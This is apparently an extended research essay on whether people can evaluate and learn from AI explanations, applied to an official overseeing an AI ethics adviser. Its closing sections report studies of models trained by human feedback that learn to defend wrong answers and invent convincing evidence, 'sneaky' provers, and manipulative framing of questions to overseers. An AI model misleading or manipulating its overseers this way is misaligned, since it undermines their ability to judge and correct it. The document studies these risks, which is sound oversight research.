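Many earlier studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people helped by the AI 74.6%. The people with help would have done better if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. A result like this can't show whether the explanations helped people judge or only persuaded them to agree with it more often.

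Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as the people using them. In their experiments, 1,626 people decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong.

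On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence figure reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, so the explanation did not improve accuracy. The other two tasks gave the same overall result.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews and so learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after every answer whether they had been right, which would have made this easier to learn.

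The logic questions are the closest of these tasks to value arguments because their explanations were reasoned arguments in ordinary language. People had the whole question in front of them and needed no special knowledge. When the AI's answer was wrong, they still did worse if they saw a short argument for it than if they saw only the answer and a confidence figure.

A much larger body of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, according to *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining the two led to losses on decisions and gains on creating content. Vaccaro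 and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the average loss may not hold for newer systems.

Overseers of very capable AI fall into the unfavourable group in both divisions, because their task is to make decisions and the AI is usually better at it. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by finding the sentences on which people still did better than the AI. Their approach requires a confidence score that reliably identifies where the AI is likely to be wrong.

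Even when people working with an AI do better than either would alone, they may not have evaluated the AI's reasoning. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model or unaided people did. In Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the conversations, people who ended with the right answer to a factual question had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended with the wrong one had sent 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. But if the suggestion is right, the advantage of working together would shrink as models came to know everything their users know.

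### When checking is cheap

People might ignore explanations because checking them takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation is as hard as doing the task themselves, many people will accept the AI's answer without doing either.

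They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. In the first, 340 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, and the rest also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions, because checking whether the path crossed a wall was much easier than solving the maze.

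In later experiments, people over-relied on the AI less when its explanation was easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". They also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

A simplified version of the reasoning is that checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × b > c

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *d* the chance that a check would expose a mistake, *b* the benefit of correcting it, and *c* the effort of checking. Suppose *b* is equivalent to ten minutes of effort and *p* is 80%. A check that exposes every mistake is then worth at most two minutes of effort. Someone can follow a highlighted path in that time but may not be able to solve a large maze. A check that exposes only one mistake in ten is worth at most 12 seconds.

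The inequality also suggests that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a perfect check is worth only six seconds on the same assumptions. Checking so little may be sensible for someone making one decision, but an overseer who catches a fault could prevent it from affecting thousands. So the organisation would have to make checking easier or reward it more than a single decision would seem to justify.

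Bonuses reduced over-reliance in the mazes but not in Jain and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that paying people to try harder helps only when effort is likely to expose the AI's mistake. Someone who looks carefully at a maze will see the path cross a wall, but may still miss a mistake about a factual claim after reading carefully about it.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct suggestions more often. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chose explanations based on what overseers preferred could therefore end up with less effective ones.

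### More confident without being more accurate

Recchia and colleagues measured how confidence changed as people tried to check an AI's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each answer first on their own, then after reading an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and finally after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

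Half the participants also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. The list did not help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups would have scored about the same by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve test questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

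The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But many seem to have treated the lack of a contradiction as support. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

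Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on whether the person would have found one if it existed. Suppose that someone starts out 75% confident in the AI's answer, and that research never seems to contradict a correct answer. If research would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, finding nothing should raise confidence to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

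If a search for errors would expose a wrong answer only 20% of the time, finding none should raise confidence only to about 79%. Non-experts reading about surgery or evidence law are probably closer to this case, but finding no error may reassure them as much as if their search were more reliable.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, also reports on ten people who answered the questions using online research but no AI. They were right 73% of the time too. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result raises the possibility that seeing an AI's answer first holds back the people who are best at research.

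In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly and recorded its answer. People typically gave this answer a 53% chance of being right before the conversation and 81% afterwards. The model's answer was right 75% of the time, and people's own final answers were right 71%. Talking to the model more than quadrupled the odds people gave to its answer when that answer was right, but also more than doubled them when it was wrong.

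Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. In an exploratory analysis, they were right more often than the other participants when the model was wrong, and they did not seem to make more mistakes elsewhere, unlike the debate group in Jain and colleagues' experiment. But the probabilities they gave matched the correct answers less well. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who trust a model that is right 75% of the time can look well calibrated without being able to identify its mistakes. Good calibration is therefore not enough to show that an overseer can evaluate an answer.

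People's opinions of the help they receive can also be misleading. On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, 63% of people who saw carefully written explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the explanations did not make people significantly more accurate. Jain and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of each verdict but did not analyse the replies, so it is unclear whether the people the AI misled were also more confident.

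These experiments measured people's confidence in an answer, which differs from the illusion of understanding that Rozenblit and Keil studied. Someone may be sure that an answer is right while knowing that they don't understand why. None of the experiments asked people to explain the AI's reasoning in their own words.

### What carries over to value arguments?

These experiments used questions with known answers, and mostly models that are now several years old. Current systems are more accurate, so following them is safer on average, but people have fewer mistakes to learn from. The explanations came from systems that had not been trained to persuade people of false answers.

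For value arguments, the first difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. The public body might assume that an adviser with an excellent forecasting record is right about ethics 95% of the time, and so show the official all its reasoning and judgments. If the adviser is actually right about contested moral questions 60% of the time, showing only the evidence might work better, as it did at first in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The AI's own confidence wouldn't settle the matter either. Jain and colleagues could test their confidence figure against correct answers, but the public body couldn't. If an adviser counts identical copies as one in all 50 runs, it might be right, or every run might share a mistaken premise.

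Without correct answers, researchers also can't measure over-reliance directly. Jain and colleagues mention moral reasoning as an area that may already lack good answers to test against. Researchers could partly make up for this by comparing how often people accept a deliberately faulty argument with and without an explanation, though this would not test whether people recognise bad values.

In ethics, a rough equivalent of showing evidence without a verdict would be to let the official read about copied pain, the body swap and the hundred synchronised copies before learning what the adviser recommends. That would keep the adviser's conclusion from influencing the official's first thoughts about the cases. But quotations from Bostrom or Zuboff can't settle how many experiences the copies have in the way that a quotation from a reliable source can settle whether strawberries contain vitamin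 C. The adviser would also choose which cases to show, so it could favour one side without stating a view.

Checking a value argument takes a lot of work, though some parts are easier than others. An official can check the adviser's arithmetic in a minute and its factual claims in an afternoon. An explanation can also make a premise easier to examine by spelling out what follows from it, as the case of copied pain does. This is a little like highlighting a path through a maze, but everyone can see where a maze's walls are, while people disagree about whether copied pain is a problem for the premise.

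The findings about confidence probably carry over better than those about accuracy, because they don't depend on the question having a known answer. An official who reads about personal identity for 20 minutes and finds no decisive objection to the adviser's second premise may well feel reassured. But someone new to the subject could easily miss a good objection or fail to recognise one, so finding none should hardly change their mind.

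Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, which is one reason to think that people keep an advantage in this area. If so, people's own judgments could supply part of the missing standard. But the official can misjudge what their own values imply, and the digital minds' interests matter as well as the official's preferences. An explanation may also change the official's opinion, and we can't tell from the new opinion alone whether the change was an improvement.

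The official could write down an opinion before seeing the adviser's answer, then record what changed it. This would not prevent misplaced confidence, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also gave their own estimates first. But it would let someone else see whether the official changed their mind because of a reason, such as the implication about copied pain, or only because the adviser disagreed.

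## Can AI teaching and reasoning tools leave people with understanding of their own?

In the experiments on AI explanations, people could look at the AI's help while they answered. But an overseer who understands an argument should be able to use it without that help, for example to judge the AI's next recommendation or to notice that its reasoning has changed. Some researchers have tested for this kind of understanding by letting people learn with AI and then taking the AI away.

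### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program handle several jobs at once. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. The programmers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Afterwards they took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding mistakes.

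The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The AI group did not finish significantly faster, although everyone in it completed both tasks and four people without AI did not.

The gap was largest on questions about finding mistakes, the skill an overseer of AI-written code needs most. People without AI had run into more errors of their own, typically three compared with one in the AI group. More of their errors involved Trio's central ideas, and they had to work out what had gone wrong. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably why the group without AI learned more.

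People with the assistant used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted them into six groups:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
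| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

Like the four people in the first row, the two with the highest average let the AI write their code, but they then questioned the AI until they understood the result. An official could do the same by reading the adviser's recommendation and then asking what it implies for copies that listen to different music.

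These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or skilled to begin with. The experiment is good evidence that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but only weak evidence that asking better questions would have prevented the loss.

Slowing people down did not seem to help by itself. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz. An official who has to tick a box beside each of the adviser's premises might likewise spend more time without understanding them any better.

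Participants were partly aware of what they had missed. The group with AI rated their learning lower, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. This awareness is more encouraging than the illusion of explanatory depth, but it came too late to change how they worked.

In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens. Overseers taking an unsupervised transfer test might also use AI, so their scores could reflect the AI's understanding instead of their own.

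### Hints, answers and practice

How an AI tutor responds can matter as much as having one. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two tutors based on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty mathematics classes at a school in Turkey, and the experiment covered four 90-minute sessions.

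According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students in each session practised problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help. During practice, one group also had an ordinary chat assistant, another had a restricted tutor, and a third had no AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, teachers contributed to the restricted tutor, which gave students hints instead of answers.

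The ordinary assistant raised practice grades by 48% and the restricted tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the restricted tutor largely avoided this loss. If students without AI had scored 40 out of 100 in both parts, those with the ordinary assistant would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam. Those with the restricted tutor would have scored about 91 in practice but only around 40 in the exam.

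Good work with an AI is therefore poor evidence of what someone has learned from it. If a public body watched its official discuss the copies fluently while the adviser was on the screen, it would have little idea how well the official could discuss them alone.

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people studied mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

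Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning physics class, in which students work on problems during the lesson. Each of the 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and another in class. According to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students learned more from the tutor in less time and felt more engaged and motivated. Kestin and colleagues tested the students straight after each lesson, so the results don't show how long the learning lasted.

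Reyes reports a randomised experiment in higher education that did include a later test. Students with access to AI learned more and still had an advantage a week later. Their essays changed little while they had AI, but improved in style and relevance when they wrote unaided the following week. This improvement was larger among students who had used AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text wrote better essays at first, but lost that advantage once they no longer had AI.

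These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies compare AI with different alternatives. It is easier for AI to beat no help at all than to beat a textbook, a web search or a good class. The studies also differ in who does the thinking. Reyes found that students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching. Bastani and colleagues found that students with the ordinary assistant used it as a crutch. Learners seem to benefit when AI explains something they then have to use, and to lose out when it does the part they were supposed to practise. That fits Hills's account, in which understanding consists of abilities, better than the idea that an AI could give people understanding just by telling them more.

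Better models may make little difference to this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT. It suggests this may be because teaching tasks rarely needed the newer version's extra abilities. Shen and Tamkin expect learning to fall further with tools that complete whole programming tasks by themselves, because users would have even less to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use may also weaken skills people already have.

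A restricted tutor would be harder to design for value arguments than for mathematics, where teachers know the right answer and can check that the hints lead towards it. In the case of the copies, almost any hint favours one side. Asking the official what a second printing of a novel adds to the story favours counting the copies as one, while asking about copied pain favours counting them separately. The tutor could ask both questions and make the official answer before it comments, but somebody would still have to decide which hints to include.

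### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In all these experiments, the AI taught people things that other people already understood. Overseers would also need to learn ideas that only the AI has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn such ideas in chess. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games, and it plays far better than any person.

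Schut and colleagues looked for the program's ideas in the numbers that its neural network computes as it examines a position. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, and found candidates by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here *v* is the concept, zₜ⁺ is the network's state after *t* moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is its state after *t* moves of a worse line. The concept must be at least as present throughout the chosen line as in the worse one. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s components, keeps the concept simple by pushing most of them to zero.

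This procedure produces many directions that are familiar or useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages:

1. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
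2. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles that called for the same concepts.

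| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around the opponent's king. In one continuation, this let AlphaZero give up its queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn was clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept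 before studying and two of the four new ones afterwards.

This experiment does test transfer, but it involved only four people, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, though random allocation makes a consistent difference less likely. Studying AlphaZero's moves may also have led the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied other surprising positions could have tested this, but the experiment had none.

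The players also may not have been able to explain what they learned. Schut and colleagues describe some of the concepts in words, but acknowledge that their descriptions may miss part of what makes the concepts work. A player could pass the test by recognising a pattern, which covers only some of Hills's six abilities. That is enough to win at chess, but an official who has to defend a decision about digital minds to the public must also be able to give the reasons for it.

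### Why chess can check the lesson

Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable standard in chess. Strong players and programs can play on from a position to see whether a strange move works, and years of results show that AlphaZero's judgment is better than a grandmaster's.

The same test in ethics would measure only how well the adviser had passed on its views. Suppose an official studies the adviser's reasoning about the copies and then applies it to new cases, such as copies that run at different times or on different planets. Even if the official has learned the reasoning perfectly and agrees with the adviser every time, the reasoning may be wrong.

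A simple model shows how teaching could then do harm. Let *p* be the share of yes-or-no questions the adviser answers correctly, and *m* the share on which the official agrees with it after the lesson. If the official agrees equally often whether the adviser is right or wrong, then

the official's accuracy = m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)

In an example with invented figures, an official agrees with an adviser 90% of the time after a lesson. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the official is right 86% of the time. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, the official is right 58% of the time. An official who was right 65% of the time before the lesson would now do worse, even though the lesson counted as a success on the transfer test. In chess, people would notice that their play had got worse because they would lose games.

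A lesson in ethics therefore has to teach the official to find faults in the adviser's reasoning as well as to follow it, so the test afterwards should include some faulty arguments.

### Can models learn to explain themselves better?

The grandmasters learned from raw calculations, which few other people could have followed. Developers can also train a model to produce reasoning that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their method trains two models:

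1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A stronger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In its helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that do so.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the process repeats.

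As training went on, people with little time to check judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. So a solution that a weak model can check also seems easier for a person to check. But training the prover to be clear limited its own gain in accuracy, which was only about half that of a model trained just to get the right answer.

People also became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions, because the same training taught the model to write convincing wrong answers. The training relies on knowing which solutions are correct, so it has no direct equivalent for arguments about values. Developers could still use a model trained this way to explain the factual parts of an argument about digital minds. People could see the solutions while judging them, so the experiment measured how easy the solutions were to check, not what people had learned.

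A clear solution is also the same for every reader, whereas a good teacher adapts to the learner. Schut and colleagues suggest letting chess players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond, so they can find out why their plan was worse. Been Kim worked on that study, and she and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for language models, which they call *agentic interpretability*. The model would talk with its user, infer what the user knows and believes, and use this to teach the user how the model works.

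In such a conversation, the official might first predict what the adviser would recommend if the copies began to hear different music. The adviser then gives its answer, and they discuss any difference. After enough rounds, the official might predict the adviser's recommendations well and notice when one doesn't fit.

This proposal has not been tested as a method of oversight. Kim and colleagues accept that it gives up some completeness in exchange for interaction, and that it is less suited to models that might deceive people. A dishonest model could use its picture of the user to choose the explanation the user is least likely to question. The method is also hard to test, because the result depends on the person as well as the model.

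### Maps, missing premises and contradictions

An older way to help people understand arguments is to have them draw *argument maps*, diagrams with the conclusion at the top, the reasons for it underneath, and lines showing which claims support which. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a Princeton seminar in which students spent a semester mapping arguments from philosophical texts, with regular feedback. Analyzing philosophical texts is closer to evaluating arguments about values than programming or chess is, though the seminar involved no AI.

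The students answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test before and after the seminar, and improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group. Markers who did not know which students had taken the seminar also scored the seminar students' essays higher than essays from a lecture course. They judged that the seminar students understood the arguments better. The students did not have a map in front of them for the test or the essays.

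But Cullen and colleagues did not assign students to the seminar at random, so those who took it may have been more motivated. These students also received much more practice and feedback than people normally get. The study is evidence for the course as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of argument maps.

A language model could map the adviser's argument in seconds, and a good map would reveal a missing premise. The adviser goes from "the copies have one set of experiences" to "every copy after the first adds nothing." That follows only if a set of experiences is worth the same however many computers produce it. An official could accept that there is only one set of experiences and still reject this premise. But an official who checks only the three numbered steps might not notice it.

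Another kind of tool could look for contradictions among the official's judgments. For example, an official may count a million contented copies as one life, think that copying severe pain would be terrible, and think that copies should count in the same way for pleasure and pain. These three views are inconsistent. A tool that pointed this out would help with Howell's worry about isolated moral beliefs, but it could not determine which view to give up. It might also push the official towards whichever answer most easily removes the contradiction, even if that meant giving up a correct judgment.

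The results from programming suggest that it matters who does the work. Students in the Princeton seminar built the maps themselves, while an official who receives a finished map may be more like the programmers who received finished code. An official might do better to draw the map first and then ask the AI what is missing. This is an inference from other kinds of task, but it would be easy to test by having some officials draw maps and others read them, then asking both groups to explain the argument unaided and look for a flaw in a new one.

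### How much could an overseer learn?

Lessons take time, even when they work. Bastani and colleagues' sessions lasted 90 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's participants needed about 20 to 30 minutes just to complete two small programming tasks. If the official needed 90 minutes for each disputed premise, four would fill a six-hour day. An adviser can produce that many in a few seconds. Lessons are therefore realistic only for premises that affect either many decisions or a few very important ones. The claim that only content distinguishes experiences could qualify, since it would affect every policy on copied minds.

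People also need time to remember what they learn and to use it well. Reyes tested students after a week, but Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, and they note that people usually develop skills over months or years. An official who understands the copies argument now may remember only its conclusion when a similar case arrives months later.

Some ideas may also be too hard for a particular learner. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because top players had the best chance of learning from AlphaZero's examples. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when working on things they can do with help but not alone. They also tested only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn, so the results don't cover concepts it couldn't. Even so, at least one grandmaster failed to learn a concept that the weaker version had learned. AlphaZero had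 given up material for space and active pieces, and the grandmaster found its move before the lesson but missed a similar one afterwards.

Part of AlphaZero's advantage comes from computing far more than a person can, and Schut and colleagues note that this capacity can't be taught. A very capable AI adviser on ethics might have this kind of advantage as well as insights that people can learn. If it has noticed a new consideration about identical minds, it may be able to teach an official that consideration with a few well-chosen cases. If its conclusion depends on weighing thousands of cases at once, the official could learn to understand any one of them and still be unable to check the conclusion.

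## Can an explanation distort the judgment it is meant to inform?

A tutor that knows how the official thinks can use that knowledge to choose the example most likely to help them understand the copies, or the one most likely to make them agree. The official may be unable to tell which it chose, and the more they learn from the tutor, the more of their judgment about digital minds comes from it. The tutor can skew that judgment without intending to deceive, because every explanation has to choose a starting point and leave something out.

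### Why an AI can't always just ask

Carlsmith thinks an AI that is unsure can often ask people for guidance, but he makes an exception for questions about manipulation. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. He expects advanced AI to face much stranger cases, because it will predict and control people's reactions far better than parents or advertisers can. Some of these cases may be too complex for people to understand, and others may leave no time to consult anyone.

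Even with a simple case and plenty of time, asking may not work. In the example of the copies, the difficulty would arise like this:

1. The adviser needs the official's view on whether a million identical copies count as one life.
2. It predicts that the official will say yes if it first compares the copies to a second printing of a novel, and no if it first describes copied pain.
3. Whichever wording it uses, the adviser has in effect picked the answer.
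4. It could tell the official about the problem and ask which wording to use. But it would have to describe the two wordings in some order and with some emphasis, and it can predict how the official will respond to that as well.

Choosing the wording at random would stop the adviser from picking the outcome, but the official's answer would then depend on chance. The difficulty disappears if the official would give the same answer under any reasonable wording. It is therefore worst on questions where people have no settled view, such as the moral status of identical copies.

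Carlsmith concludes that the AI itself has to handle such cases in ways people would endorse on reflection. He suggests training it on good examples of human reasoning about them. He thinks people might postpone some other philosophical questions until AI can help, but by then the AI will already be able to manipulate the people it helps.

### Could questions corrupt the overseer?

Dai and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had discussed a related worry in 2019, in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah argued that overseers who care about philosophy will also worry about their values drifting. He thought that if they are cautious and make this clear, a corrigible AI will take care not to corrupt them. Dai answered that people can want to be cautious without knowing how. He added that in a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI might have to ask its overseers about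 many things, and the questions themselves could corrupt the overseers' values.

Shah replied that a corrupting question would presumably also corrupt a person who thought of it unaided, so the problem doesn't depend on AI. Overseers could develop a theory of value corruption with the AI's help, and the AI could hold back risky questions until the theory was ready. This plan is sensible for decisions that can wait. But an AI could ask thousands of questions that nobody would otherwise have thought of, and it would need some way to recognise the risky ones before the theory existed. Working on the theory would also involve explaining things to the overseers, which could itself distort their judgment.

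Dai preferred two other approaches. One was to understand philosophical reasoning (metaphilosophy) well enough for an AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other was to have an AI use idealised versions of people to undo the corruption afterwards. Shah asked why a corrigible AI couldn't help with both. Dai doubted that it would help much with metaphilosophy if people had made little progress by then, though he admitted that his arguments against relying on corrigibility weren't conclusive. He later wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy.

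### Training that rewards approval

An AI could also learn to mislead people because its training rewards answers that they approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), one model typically learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and another then trains to earn high scores from it.

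Wen and colleagues trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, giving an argument for each answer. For the programs, they used passing two easy tests in place of human approval. Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
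|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' accuracy had barely improved, but they defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could still pass every test the evaluators wrote.

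These figures now deserve little weight. The models are several generations old, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. However, they do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model learned to win a weaker AI judge's approval for wrong answers, also suggests that the danger is real.

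Wen and colleagues could compare approval with accuracy because their questions had known answers. Developers who trained an adviser on officials' approval of its moral arguments would see approval rise but would have no measure of accuracy, so they could easily conclude that the adviser was becoming wiser when it was only becoming more persuasive.

### How AI beat champion debaters

More recent experiments measured how well AI persuades people when it tries to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Some talked to an AI and others to one of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved people's ratings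 by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. After eight hours of coaching, with access to the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 without them.

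Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also largely unable to tell when they were hearing false claims. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up was only 0.05. Feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

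The results matter for teaching because Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, which is also how a tutor teaches. An official who feels they have learned a lot from the adviser therefore has little evidence that what they learned is true. But a tutor trained to present both sides might not push opinions in one direction as these models did.

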